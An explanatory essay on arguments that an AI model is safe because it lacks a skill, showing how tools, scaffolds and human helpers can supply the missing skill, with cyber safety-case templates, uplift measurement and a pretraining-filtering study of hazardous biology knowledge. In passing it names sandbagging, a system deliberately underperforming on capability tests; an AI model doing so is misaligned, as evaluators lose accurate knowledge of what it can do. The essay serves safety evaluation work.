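# How tools and human help can supply skills an AI model lacks, and what that means for arguments about cyber and biological risk

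## What an argument from a missing skill claims

General-purpose AI models learn from large bodies of data and can then write text, answer technical questions, produce software and do many other tasks. Before releasing a new model, developers test whether it could help someone mount a serious cyberattack or make a biological weapon, and some governments run their own tests. The reassuring part of these assessments is often that the model lacks a necessary skill. For example, the argument might be that a model knows a great deal of biology but cannot physically do laboratory work, so the dangerous project remains out of reach.

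A *component-based risk argument* is the claim that a harmful outcome is out of reach because at least one necessary component is missing. A *component* is one skill or resource that a larger task needs. In the argument's simplest form, a project needs steps 1 to n and the model fails at step k, so the model cannot enable the project. The argument is appealing partly because one failure is enough to reach the conclusion, so nobody has to study the other steps. It also fits the uneven abilities of real models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes AI capabilities as "jagged", meaning that leading systems do well at some hard tasks and fail at easier ones, such as counting the objects in an image.

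The conclusion does not follow, though. If the model fails at step k, it cannot finish the project alone. To conclude that it "cannot enable" the project, we must also assume that no other person or tool will do step k. That premise is easy to leave unstated, and it concerns the people and software around the model at least as much as the model itself.

A related but more careful argument is the *inability argument*, which claims that a system is safe because it could not do the harmful thing even without safeguards. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets out the steps. A red team (testers who play the adversary) lists the ways users or the AI itself could cause a catastrophe. The team then designs *proxy tasks*, which are safe, measurable stand-ins for the dangerous tasks, chosen so that a system that fails them would also fail at the real thing. For the argument to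 hold, the system must fail the proxy tasks even after extra training on them. That training must have brought out the best the system can do (testers call this effort *elicitation*), and the system must not pick up the ability later, while in use. Lastly, the red team must be roughly as inventive as the people it worries about. Clymer and colleagues thought this last condition hard to justify, because users can build extra software around a model and testers will probably not find the best version of that software.

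The sketch in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) includes a margin for one year of expected gains from better software and better prompting, after which the developer must write a new case. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, anyone who uses capability tests to show that a system is safe is implicitly making an inability argument, even without a formal safety case, and confidence in that argument should fall as the scores approach the danger threshold.

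### Models and the systems around them

A model by itself takes in text or images and produces text. It cannot open a web page or run a program, but it can write a request for other software to do so. That software is called the *scaffold*, or harness. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the harness assembles the model's input from the task description, the list of tools and the record of earlier steps. The harness also reads the model's output, carries out any tool request, deals with errors, shortens the record when it grows too long and decides when to stop. The model retains nothing from earlier steps except what the harness includes in its next input.

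Common tools include code execution and *retrieval*, which fetches outside text, for example by web search, and adds it to the model's input. An *agent* is a model that takes many steps by itself within a scaffold. A *multi-agent setup* has several model instances that divide a task or check each other's work.

The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes the same distinction, defining an AI system as one or more models combined with other components, such as user interfaces or content filters. The European Commission interprets the EU's AI Act to mean that an agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and count as an AI system. The same model can be part of quite different systems. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 share the same underlying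 model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for Mythos.

"The model cannot do this" and "the model with its tools and its user cannot do this" are separate claims, and a test of the first may be weak evidence about the second. The blogger thezvi reports in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Claude Fable 5 passed 29.8% of a set of 100 real-world prompts about PDF documents, 72.7% with an internal harness, and 87.6% with Python tools. Zhang and colleagues cite scores for Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering, of 45.9% in one harness and 55.4% in another.

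The effect varies between models. On a related coding test, *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of harness design, reports scores from 33.6% to 53.6% across harnesses for the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only from 73.2% to 77.6% for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, found that for models with downloadable weights, changing the harness affected the cost of a run more than its accuracy. A tool helps most when it provides something the model lacks, and a model that already solves nearly everything has little to gain.

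*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) used 22 benchmarks to estimate, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well rankings would hold up under a fresh draw of test conditions. Rankings of fixed pairs of model and scaffold scored 0.935 to 0.994. Rankings of the models themselves scored 0.148 to 0.841, and even an unlimited supply of similar tasks would have added at most 0.097, because too few scaffolds had been tested. These results concern rankings rather than a pass or fail on one skill, but a failure recorded in one scaffold is still primarily a fact about that pair of model and scaffold.

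### A chain of steps

The usual way to put numbers on a project with several necessary steps is to multiply. If step 1 succeeds with probability p1, step 2 with probability p2 and so on, and the steps are independent, the whole project succeeds with probability

P = p1 × p2 × … × pn.

Suppose someone wants to restore an old clock and has only a manual in a language they cannot read. They have to get the manual translated, find the fault, take the movement apart and reassemble it with the repaired part, and regulate the clock so that it keeps time. With a chat model's help, they have a 0.9 chance of getting the translation right and the same chance of finding the fault. They also have a 0.9 chance of regulating the clock correctly, without help. But they have never handled anything so small, so their chance of taking the movement apart and reassembling it successfully is 0.05. The chance that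 all four steps succeed is P = 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.9, or about 3.6%.

If a retired clockmaker does the handwork, with a 0.8 chance of doing it well, P rises from 3.6% to about 58%, even though the model hasn't changed. If a better model had instead made the translation perfect, raising that step from 0.9 to 1, P would have risen only to about 4.1%.

This is because multiplying one step by some factor multiplies the whole product by the same factor. A step at 0.05 can grow twentyfold, but a step at 0.9 can grow only by a ninth. Economists know the pattern from Michael Kremer's theory of production, in which one botched task can spoil the finished product. In *Kremer's O-ring theory of economic development*, Collins calculates that ten tasks at 95% each yield about 60% of what flawless workers would produce, and that one worker who fails half the time halves the output of nine perfect colleagues.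 A missing skill therefore does provide strong protection for as long as it stays missing.

### What the formula leaves out

The steps in a real task are seldom independent. A model that can translate a passage about escapements probably also knows enough about clocks to help find the fault. If the three strong steps in the example always succeeded or failed together, the chance of completing all three would be 0.9, rather than the 0.73 the formula gives. Each step's probability should therefore be conditional on all the earlier steps having succeeded.

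People find this hard to do, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, called the resulting mistake the "Multiple-Stage Fallacy". His example was the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast, which listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination, gave him a 50% chance of clearing each, and arrived at about 2%. Once Trump had cleared four, the same method gave him a 25% chance of clearing the other two, while prediction markets gave him 74%. Yudkowsky also complained that people who make such lists overlook other routes to the goal and tend to choose middling probabilities, so anyone can make an event look unlikely by adding stages (ten stages at 80% each give about 11%). Jeff Kaufman, whose estimate for cryonics Yudkowsky had attacked in the same post, replied that his own figures were conditional and that he had looked for other routes and found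 none nearly as likely. A commenter recalled that top forecasters in the Good Judgement Project broke questions down this way all the time. Kaufman's defence seems right to the extent that multiplying the probabilities is sound if they are conditional and the steps are really necessary. The second condition is harder to meet in a component-based risk argument, because a step may be necessary only on the route the assessor had in mind.

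The formula also assumes only one attempt per step. If the owner can try again, the probability that at least one of r independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^r. Ten attempts with a 5% chance each give about a 40% chance of completing the step, which would raise the chance of completing the whole restoration to 29% without a clockmaker. This assumes that a failed attempt breaks nothing, that the owner can tell it failed, and that the next attempt does not fail for the same reason. Beginners often repeat the same mistake, so the true chance of completing the step may be much closer to 5%.

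Other omissions make the estimate too high. Work can be lost when it changes hands. The owner has to explain the diagnosis to the clockmaker and later understand what the clockmaker did, and if each exchange goes right nine times in ten, 58% falls to 47%. Errors can also go unnoticed. A mistranslated measurement looks just like a correct one, so even careful people downstream will work from the wrong number. Zhang and colleagues describe the same problem in agents. When a correction is slow to reach the model, it keeps acting on a corrupted state and the damage compounds. A person in the loop may not catch the error. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns of "automation bias", a tendency to trust AI output without enough scrutiny. Because the estimate could be too high or too low, multiplying guessed probabilities is more useful for finding where an argument is sensitive than for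 estimating the risk.

### Uplift and its baseline

*Uplift* is how much better people perform with an AI model than without it. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) measures it as a ratio, U = HAI / H, where HAI is the performance of people with the AI and H is the performance of people with only web search, documentation and other ordinary tools.

The clock example shows why we need to choose the baseline carefully. Suppose the owner, with a dictionary and a search engine but no model, has a 0.3 chance of understanding the manual and a 0.5 chance of finding the fault.

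| | Without the model | With the model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clockmaker | 0.7% | 3.6% | 5.4 |
| With the clockmaker | 10.8% | 58% | 5.4 |

The ratio is the same in both rows because the clockmaker's factor cancels out, but the gain in percentage points is about 3 in the first row and 48 in the second. A ratio alone can therefore hide how much the rest of the team matters. A tester who compared an owner with neither helper to an owner with both would report an uplift of 86, most of it due to the clockmaker. This is why the comparison must be with the same person, using the same tools, without the model. A more skilled comparison group would also distort the result, by making the model look useless.

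A person can do a task for the first time only once, so in practice researchers assign people to groups at random. Vaccaro and colleagues also ask for a third condition, in which the AI works alone. If the model translates the manual correctly nine times in ten and so does the owner using the model, uplift over the unaided 0.3 is threefold, but the owner has added nothing. When the unaided success rate H is zero, the ratio becomes infinite, which they treat as a warning that the AI has made a wholly new ability available. If the unaided group nearly always completes a task, that task cannot show uplift, however good the model is.

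The word "uplift" is not used consistently. One developer's framework, excerpted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), sets its threshold at "material uplift (beyond other publicly available research or tools)", which is close to the definition above. But *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that OpenAI has applied the word to differences between versions of a model, with no people involved. The same guidelines warn that comparison groups may use AI anyway, which shrinks the measured difference. The outcome matters as much as the baseline. In a trial on a harmless task, described in *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), five researchers reproduced the computations of 20 scientific papers, with and without an agent. The agent saved them time and helped them get past obstacles, but they had no way to check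 whether the reproductions were correct, and they were also coauthors of the study. Faster work is a benefit, but it is weaker evidence that people can now do something they could not do before.

### Four questions

"Biology" or "hacking" is too broad a description of a missing skill. The clock owner, for example, lacked steady hands, which no amount of reading would have supplied.

It matters what supplied the missing skill, because a search tool, a program, a second model and a skilled person differ in how easily someone else could get them.

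Compared with what? The gain may belong to the model, or to something that the comparison group went without.

It matters whether anyone measured the missing part by itself, because a test of the whole task can miss a large improvement in one part. In the clock example, without the clockmaker, a model that raised only the chance of a successful translation from 0.3 to 0.9 would raise the chance of a finished clock from 0.7% to 2%. A trial with fifty owners that counted only finished clocks would almost certainly miss that improvement.

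## A template for arguing that a model cannot help with cyberattacks

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers in the nuclear, rail and aviation industries have long written them. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) explains how a developer could write one arguing that a model lacks the skills to make cyberattacks worse. It is the fullest public statement of a component-based risk argument. The template is for a hypothetical system, so it contains no test results, but it shows which results a developer would need and how they would lead to the conclusion.

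### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

The template uses a notation called Claims Arguments Evidence. A *claim* is a statement about the world, such as "this system would not help attackers". The top-level claims are too broad to test, so the writer replaces them with narrower ones until each can be checked against *evidence*, such as a test score or an independent review.

In this notation, an *argument* is the step from one level of claims to the next. Some steps split a claim into parts. Others replace a claim with a similar one that is easier to test, for example by using a score on a set of exercises as a measure of real skill at finding software flaws. Each step depends on a side-claim, either that the parts cover the whole claim or that the exercises resemble the real work.

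A *defeater* is a stated reason why the argument might fail. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies a general method for judging safety cases to this template. It distinguishes defeaters that contradict a claim, defeaters that challenge the quality of the evidence, and "undercutting" defeaters, which are reasons why sound evidence might still not support the claim. Most objections to component-based arguments are undercutting. They are reasons why the project might still be within reach even though the model failed the test. Under this method, an unresolved defeater leaves the claim it targets unsupported, along with every claim above it in the argument.

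### One branch, from the top claim to a test score

The top claim is that deploying the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Goemans and colleagues split it into a claim about conventional attacks, which use known techniques, and a claim about novel ones. They then divide the conventional claim into *risk models*, each of which combines an attacker, a type of attack and a target.

The template's worked example is a "technical non-expert" who looks for and exploits weaknesses in critical national infrastructure, such as energy or water supply. This person might be a data analyst or engineer who knows little or nothing about cybersecurity and has up to $1,000 and several weeks. The template has seven tiers of attacker, from a novice with no technical background to a well-resourced state. The tier just above the technical non-expert is the "cybersecurity apprentice", who typically has one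 to three years of professional experience and a similar budget.

In this template, a system provides *uplift* only if it raises an attacker to the level of a higher tier, so the developer has to show that a non-expert with the system cannot match an apprentice. By this definition, a non-expert who improves a great deal but stays just short of an apprentice has received no uplift.

Nobody can test this on real infrastructure, so the next step uses two sets of capture-the-flag challenges (CTFs) as proxy tasks, one for finding weaknesses and one for exploiting them. CTFs are security exercises that people solve by finding a hidden string in a practice system. The threshold on each set is the apprentice's level of performance. To set it, testers need to know how well non-experts and apprentices do with only internet search. Goemans and colleagues would prefer to measure this by experiment, although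 volunteers may not have the motivation or constraints of real attackers. Expert estimates can also help.

This branch of the argument ends in a claim narrow enough to check, for example that the system did not score above the apprentice baseline on the discovery exercises. The score is the evidence, and a second reviewer confirms it.

In the template, Goemans and colleagues write that the exercises are adequate if failure to pass the threshold "in either task suite" implies that the risk model is of no concern. "Either" could mean both suites or just one. If failing one is enough, the argument depends entirely on nobody else supplying the half of the work that the system failed at. The diagram shows a separate claim for each suite, which suggests that the system has to fail both.

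### Where the template allows for outside help

The claim about conventional attacks includes tools, because it covers any "realistic setting", including the fine-tuning (extra training on chosen examples), scaffolding, computing budget and internet access that people might plausibly give the system. Skilled colleagues are harder to place because each of the lower tiers describes one person with one general level of skill. An amateur who knows a specialist does not fit neatly into any of them.

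The template has three kinds of test. In a human uplift experiment, people work on the tasks while chatting with the system. In a fully automated evaluation, an agent works alone. Goemans and colleagues consider automated tests important because a technically skilled attacker could build an agent that achieves more than the same attacker would by chatting with the model. (RAND, an American research organisation, later ran a trial of people with chatbots and then a re-test with an agent.)

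The third setup is an automated evaluation with human oversight. An evaluator can give the agent extra prompts, adjust its scaffold or offer other guidance, and can vary the amount of help to find the minimum the agent needs to succeed. This is probably the most useful of the three setups for a component-based argument, because it measures how far the agent is from succeeding alone. If two agents both fail alone, one that succeeds after a single hint is much less reassuring than one that still fails with an expert guiding it.

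The developer also has to show that the tests brought out what the system can do. Under the template's most demanding standard, testers use better prompts, tools such as a web browser, agent scaffolds and fine-tuning. They keep improving these until they see no more spurious failures and further work brings little gain. They also watch public leaderboards for agents to learn what other people are adding to similar models.

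How much elicitation is needed depends on the attacker in the risk model. Goemans and colleagues think limited elicitation may be enough when the attacker is unsophisticated. That is reasonable if the conclusion concerns only that attacker. But if a model fails with the tools a data analyst would use, that is weak evidence that it would also fail for a team that builds its own tools.

### Interaction effects and unsupported assumptions

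One of the template's defeaters is that interaction effects may prevent combined scores, within or between the two sets of exercises, from capturing everything the system can do in the real world. A calculation with invented figures shows how this could happen.

Suppose an apprentice succeeds on half the targets at the discovery stage and half at the exploitation stage, and success at one is unrelated to success at the other. The apprentice then completes both stages on a quarter of the targets. A non-expert using the model succeeds on only 40% at each stage, and so falls below both thresholds. But if those successes are on the same targets, the non-expert completes both stages on 40% of them and beats the apprentice at the combined task, which is the one that matters. Testers can't detect this from separate scores, so they would have to run the two stages together.

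Another defeater is that commercial pressure could lead evaluators to choose tasks the system does badly on. Goemans and colleagues suggest addressing both problems by having outsiders validate the tasks and thresholds, or by having the developer follow an external standard. Outside validation helps with biased task selection, but it helps with interaction effects only if the reviewers look at how the tasks fit together.

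The template assumes three side-claims without giving evidence. The first is that every possible cyberattack is either conventional or novel, which needs no evidence because the two categories are opposites. The second is that the choice of tasks and the thresholds are the only aspects of the proxy tasks that could be inadequate. The third is that a test can understate the system's abilities for only two important reasons, either because the testers did not try hard enough or because the system deliberately underperformed (known as *sandbagging*).

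The assumption about proxy tasks is a large one. Even if the exercises were realistic and the baselines accurate for a person working alone with the system, they would not show what happens when that person also has a specialist tool or a capable colleague. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge the general difficulty, asking how a developer could know that it has found all the relevant risk models, or how many evaluation setups are enough. They call dealing with this uncertainty "perhaps the core challenge" for safety cases of this kind.

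### From the easiest risk model to the harder ones

No developer can test every combination of attacker, attack and target. Goemans and colleagues therefore propose testing at least the "easiest" risk models, those involving the least sophisticated capabilities that could cause harm. They argue that if the system cannot enable these, another area of high concern is unlikely. The UK AI Security Institute goes further in its summary, saying that a system incapable of the easiest risky actions is "very likely" incapable of more difficult ones.

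This is plausible for a system working alone, since one that fails beginners' exercises will usually fail advanced ones too. But a risk model also includes a person, and the risk depends on which skills that person lacks.

Let E be the set of skills that the attacker in the easy scenario needs but lacks, and let D be the corresponding set for the difficult scenario. Let M be the set of skills the model can supply. The model enables a scenario if M contains every missing skill. Suppose the model fails the easy scenario, so M lacks something in E. We can conclude that it also fails the difficult scenario, whatever its other skills, only if everything in E is also in D. If some skill is in E but not in D, a model with exactly the skills in D would fail the easy scenario and enable the difficult one.

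This condition usually holds when the same person faces a harder target and nothing else changes, because they still lack everything they lacked before. It can easily fail when a more skilled person takes over.

The clock example from the previous section, where the owner cannot read the manual and has unsteady hands, shows the problem. Suppose a professional clockmaker is repairing a more delicate clock and cannot read its manual either. The clockmaker has a 0.9 chance of finding the fault once the manual is translated, a 0.6 chance of doing the handwork and a 0.9 chance of regulating the clock. The model again raises the chance of a correct translation from 0.3 to 0.9.

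| | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Owner, ordinary clock | 0.7% | 3.6% |
| Clockmaker, delicate clock | 15% | 44% |

The model nearly triples the clockmaker's chance of success on a harder job, but a tester who looked only at the easier clock might conclude that the model hardly matters, because the owner fails there more than nineteen times in twenty even with its help. That conclusion would be wrong because the model is good at translation but useless for handwork, and only the owner needs help with the handwork.

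It is hard to measure whether AI helps weak or strong attackers more. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modelled nine attack scenarios, with attackers ranging from amateurs to the most capable institutions. For each scenario they estimated the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage, both without AI and with the best AI of late 2025. Expected harm rose with AI in seven of the nine, but AI did not consistently help either weaker or stronger attackers more. The chance of success rose in all but two, a data-breach scenario with attackers from the second-lowest of five tiers and an espionage scenario with attackers from the highest. So the estimates show no gain for one group of fairly weak attackers but gains for some stronger ones, which is the pattern that would make the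 inference fail.

These estimates are weak evidence, though. Nine human experts assessed one scenario. For the rest, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played five expert personas, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values. Murray and colleagues attribute some of the apparent declines partly to the model giving narrower ranges than the baseline data, and call the results illustrative. The estimates are a reason to test the stronger attackers separately, but they do not show that the inference fails in practice.

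Some developers' thresholds already require such a test. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compiles them. Microsoft's highest cyber threshold has two alternative conditions, one about help for a low-skilled attacker and one about help for a well-resourced expert. A threshold from the AI company Magic includes a tenfold cut in certain costs for a malicious expert. A test on non-experts would not show whether a model meets either of the conditions about experts.

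*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, instead excludes people with no technical training, because they could not act on the model's guidance, and experts, because they could already plan or carry out an attack without it. The reason for excluding beginners also calls for care with the easiest risk model, since a beginner may fail because they cannot use good advice. Excluding experts makes sense if the question is who becomes newly dangerous, but it leaves open how much the model helps experts.

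Another option is to organise the assessment by stage. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) uses representative *attack chains*, the sequences of stages that cyber operations must complete. It chooses these chains partly by analysing more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, then looks for bottlenecks, the stages that have traditionally required the most time, effort or knowledge from attackers. This approach can detect a large gain at one stage even if no group of attackers has yet moved up a tier.

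### Safety margins and revision after deployment

Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that the template offers no guarantee, because developers cannot see every enhancement people build and a state might fine-tune a model on private data the testers do not have. To allow for both, they propose setting conservative thresholds, so that a model can improve somewhat in the real world without becoming dangerous.

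They do not say how large the margin should be. A margin works better against gradual improvement, such as slightly better prompts, than against someone supplying a whole missing component. In the clock example, the retired clockmaker raised the chance of successful handwork from 0.05 to 0.8, which no modest margin would have covered. To find out how much protection a component's absence provides, testers would have to supply the component and measure the result.

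Their other answer is to revise the safety case after deployment. The developer monitors how the system is used and how wider threats develop, updates the case when circumstances change, and keeps an emergency plan for taking the system offline. Goemans and colleagues list two defeaters here as well. Harm could occur before the developer responds, especially with openly released models, which nobody can recall. Developers also have strong incentives not to withdraw a product.

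The template uses revision to support its claim about novel attacks, but relies on tests for conventional ones. If someone connected the model to a better tool and this made a familiar kind of attack feasible, the attack would still count as conventional. Monitoring might well detect the change, but the argument would be stronger if it required new tests whenever important new tools appeared.

The AI Security Institute considers the template suitable only for systems with low enough capabilities. It expects developers of more capable systems to argue that their safeguards work, although those arguments will usually still include some claims about what the system cannot do. For example, a developer that relies on safeguards against misuse would still have to show that the system is not capable enough to cause harm intentionally.

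### What later work has done with the template

Goemans and colleagues treated each claim as simply true or false and suggested that later work attach probabilities. Barrett and colleagues tried this on a fragment of the novel-attacks branch, which they expanded into a claim that the developer could detect a new type of attack and take the system offline within seven days. The fragment has seven components. If they are independent and each has probability p, the whole has probability p^7, so 95% confidence in the whole requires

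p = 0.95^(1/7) ≈ 0.993,

or about 99.3% confidence in each component. This is the same multiplication that makes a long attack look unlikely, now applied to the argument for safety. It has the same weakness, because the components are not really independent. One team and one budget might be responsible for both the monitoring and the shutdown. Barrett and colleagues also note that the method penalises thoroughness, since every additional claim with any doubt attached lowers the total. The exact figure therefore matters less than the general point that several fairly convincing steps can add up to an unconvincing case.

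Barrett and colleagues also had 50 simulated experts, all instances of the small model GPT-4o-mini, estimate how likely each of the template's eight defeaters was to hold. The estimates for seven of them were between 62% and 73%, including 68% for the one about combined scores. Repeated runs gave similar answers, which shows that the procedure is stable but not that it is accurate. The researchers expected further work on the safety case to mitigate or remove most of the defeaters.

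Their checklist for reviewers may be more useful. One item is the risk that "uplift" has a stricter meaning near the top of an argument than lower down. Goemans and colleagues had themselves called for a broader definition that would include larger or more frequent attacks, which an attacker could carry out without moving up a tier.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises the template from the standpoint of traditional safety engineering. The paper objects that the claim about novel attacks rests directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two. This seems fair, because records of monitoring and an emergency plan show that a developer has prepared a response but don't show that it would come in time. The paper also objects that safety cases for AI concentrate on tests before release, whereas an aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions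 made throughout its development. Goemans and colleagues deliberately limited the template to deployment decisions, so this second objection is more a criticism of its scope than of its reasoning.

In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 112 studies and called the template a strong worked example with narrow coverage. They developed a more general set of claims, arguments and types of evidence, and illustrated them with a government system for evaluating tenders. They argue that nobody can assess a model's safety separately from its prompts, retrieval, tools and users' workflows, and they list expanded tool access among the changes that invalidate earlier evidence. By that standard, a developer would have to reopen an inability case when the model gained a new tool, even if the model had not changed.

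## Models trained without hazardous biology text, tested with and without a source

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models without knowledge of biology related to weapons, measured what the models could not do without it, and then supplied it from outside. The team came mainly from EleutherAI (a research group that publishes open models), the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. They wanted a safeguard for models that anyone can download. Developers usually train a finished model to refuse dangerous questions, which leaves the knowledge inside it. O'Brien and colleagues instead used *pretraining data filtering*, removing the relevant text before training began so that the model would never learn it.

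The researchers trained several models from scratch, all with the same design and 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Each model trained on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), first from general web text and then from a smaller mixture with more science and question-answering practice. Only the filtering differed, so the researchers could attribute differences in the scores to the text that the filters removed.

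### Taking the knowledge out

Both filters used a list of about 6,200 scientific terms, which a language model had extracted from papers that specialists considered relevant. The "strong" filter removed every document containing two or more of the terms, which was 8.42% of the documents in the first phase of training and 9.36% in the second. The "weak" filter worked the same way in the first phase, but in the second a small classifier screened the flagged documents and many were kept, so only 4.96% were removed.

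On one labelled sample, the list caught 98% of the relevant documents, but more than half of what it flagged was harmless. The researchers chose to remove too much rather than too little, and this barely reduced the models' general performance. On MMLU, a broad test of school and professional knowledge, the unfiltered model scored 44.9%, the weakly filtered one 44.8% and the strongly filtered one 43.2%. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

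Filtering may be harder in other settings. The web text in this experiment was in English, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the internet's many languages as one obstacle to filtering. Another is that whether a text counts as harmful depends on its context.

### Questions a model can answer without the knowledge

The main test was WMDP-Bio, a public set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions with four options each, so random guessing scores about 25%. Specialists wrote the questions about facts that are closely related to hazardous ones but harmless in themselves, which makes the test a proxy for hazardous knowledge.

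A model can score much higher than 25% without knowing any biology, though. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46%. When they showed three larger models the answer options without the questions, the models scored between 50% and 55%. A filter that worked perfectly could therefore still leave a model scoring 46%, and readers would conclude that the filter had failed.

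The researchers controlled for this in two ways. They set aside the 405 questions that all three larger models had answered correctly from the options alone, which left 868 "robust" questions. They also made a *cloze* (fill-in) version of 1,076 questions, in which they gave the model only the question. They then calculated the probability the model assigned to each of the four answers, corrected for length, and counted the most probable one as its choice. Since the options never appeared side by side, the model could not compare them for clues.

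| | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| All WMDP-Bio questions | 52.8% | 39.9% | 41.2% |
| Questions with a known shortcut | 73.3% | 49.1% | 56.8% |
| Robust questions | 43.2% | 34.7% | 33.9% |
| Cloze questions | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |

Filtering removed about half of the unfiltered model's margin over chance on the robust questions and nearly all of it on the cloze questions. The filtered models may therefore have kept some knowledge that they could show only when they saw the options, or the robust questions may still contain undetected clues. The cloze scores favour the second explanation, but only weakly, because even the unfiltered model scored just 11 points above chance on that test, which left little room for a drop.

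The filter might also have removed multiple-choice practice material, leaving the filtered models worse at that format in general. To check this, O'Brien and colleagues gave the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one extra training on nearly 99,000 documents of multiple-choice questions, screened with the same list of terms. Both gained about two points on the robust questions, and the gap between them remained almost ten points, so lack of practice does not explain it.

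### The same questions with the abstract in view

The researchers then tested the models with the missing knowledge supplied. They took 1,000 abstracts of biology papers and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write multiple-choice questions from them. Each question had to have one correct answer that an expert would know without the abstract. A non-expert had to find the question hard without the abstract and trivial with it. The model saw only the question and the options in the *closed-book* test, and also saw the abstract in the *open-book* test.

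The filtered model scored close to chance in the closed-book test and slightly below the unfiltered model in the open-book test. EleutherAI's post on the work, also titled *Deep Ignorance*, suggests that the best performance may require both knowledge learned in training and text supplied in the prompt, which would explain the gap in the open-book test.

This comparison isolates one component unusually well, because the same model answered the same questions with and without an abstract that supplied the particular facts it couldn't recall. High open-book scores were likely, since the questions were meant to be trivial for anyone holding the abstract. But it was not certain that the filtered models could still read the abstracts, because the filter had removed most of the documents that use this vocabulary. The remaining text was evidently enough for the models to learn to read them, at least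 well enough to pick out a stated fact.

The closed-book result also comes from the conditions most favorable to the filter. The abstracts came from the same collection of papers as the filter's list of terms, so the questions covered exactly the subjects the filter was built to remove.

O'Brien and colleagues did find that a safeguard called *circuit breaking* lowered the open-book scores. Circuit breaking is extra training that disrupts a model's internal processing when it encounters a chosen subject. Filtered models with this training answered fewer questions correctly, even when the text they were given contained the answer. This makes sense because filtering removes facts, while circuit breaking interferes with using them. In downloadable models, however, circuit breaking is much less durable than filtering.

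In the open-book test the right passage was always there. EleutherAI calls this "perfect retrieval", with nothing noisy, misleading or contradictory in the text. A real search can fail. Let r be the chance that a search returns a passage containing the answer, a the model's accuracy when it has that passage, and m its accuracy from memory. If useless passages do no harm, its accuracy with search is

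S = r × a + (1 − r) × m.

Suppose, with invented figures, that filtering lowers m, the score without a source, from 0.5 to 0.25 and leaves a, the score with one, at 0.9. Without search, the filtered model scores 25 points lower. If half of searches succeed, the unfiltered model scores 70% and the filtered model about 58%, which halves the difference. If every search succeeds, the difference disappears. The effect of filtering on a model that can search is therefore proportional to how often the search fails.

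*RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), which measures how often models give unsafe answers when they can draw on retrieved documents, provides some evidence that the content of the passage matters and that merely giving a model more text to read changes little. In every model tested, unsafe answers were most common when one of the documents contained the harmful answer, and models behaved most safely when the documents were irrelevant. Those models had not been through O'Brien and colleagues' filter, and the benchmark partly measures willingness to answer, so its results cannot be used to estimate r.

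### Whether someone who can search needs the model

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that wherever a model can use a search tool, a person could probably use it directly, so the model is likely to offer only limited uplift. The open-book test showed that a source restores a skill to the model, but it did not measure uplift.

The objection is right about the questions in this test. If a non-expert can easily answer a question with the abstract, the model has nothing to add once somebody has found the abstract. Measuring uplift would require questions that people often get wrong even when they have the source.

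More generally, a person who looks something up has to find the source and then understand it well enough to use it. Call the chances of success f and c without the model, and f′ and c′ with it. The uplift is then

U = (f′ × c′) / (f × c).

The objection assumes that both chances stay the same. In the clock example, the model raised the owner's chance of understanding the foreign-language manual from 0.3 to 0.9. Finding the manual was not the difficulty, so the model's uplift is threefold however good the search engine is. If the manual had been in the owner's own language, the chance of understanding it might have been 0.9 with or without the model.

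Finding the right information can also be the hard part. A beginner may not know what to search for because they don't know the technical name for a problem, while a model can often supply the name from a plain description. Sometimes no single document contains the answer. Someone comparing forty repair reports, some of which contradict each other, has to decide which of them apply to a particular clock. Even if each report is easy to read, the reader might lack the skill or time to compare them.

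The objection that a person could quickly look up a missing fact is weakest when an agent is working with nobody watching and ready to step in. The agent may need a fact halfway through a long task, and if it can neither recall nor fetch it, the task stops. For an agent, the open-book score is therefore a better guide than the closed-book score, although one correct answer is weak evidence that the agent can do the rest of the task.

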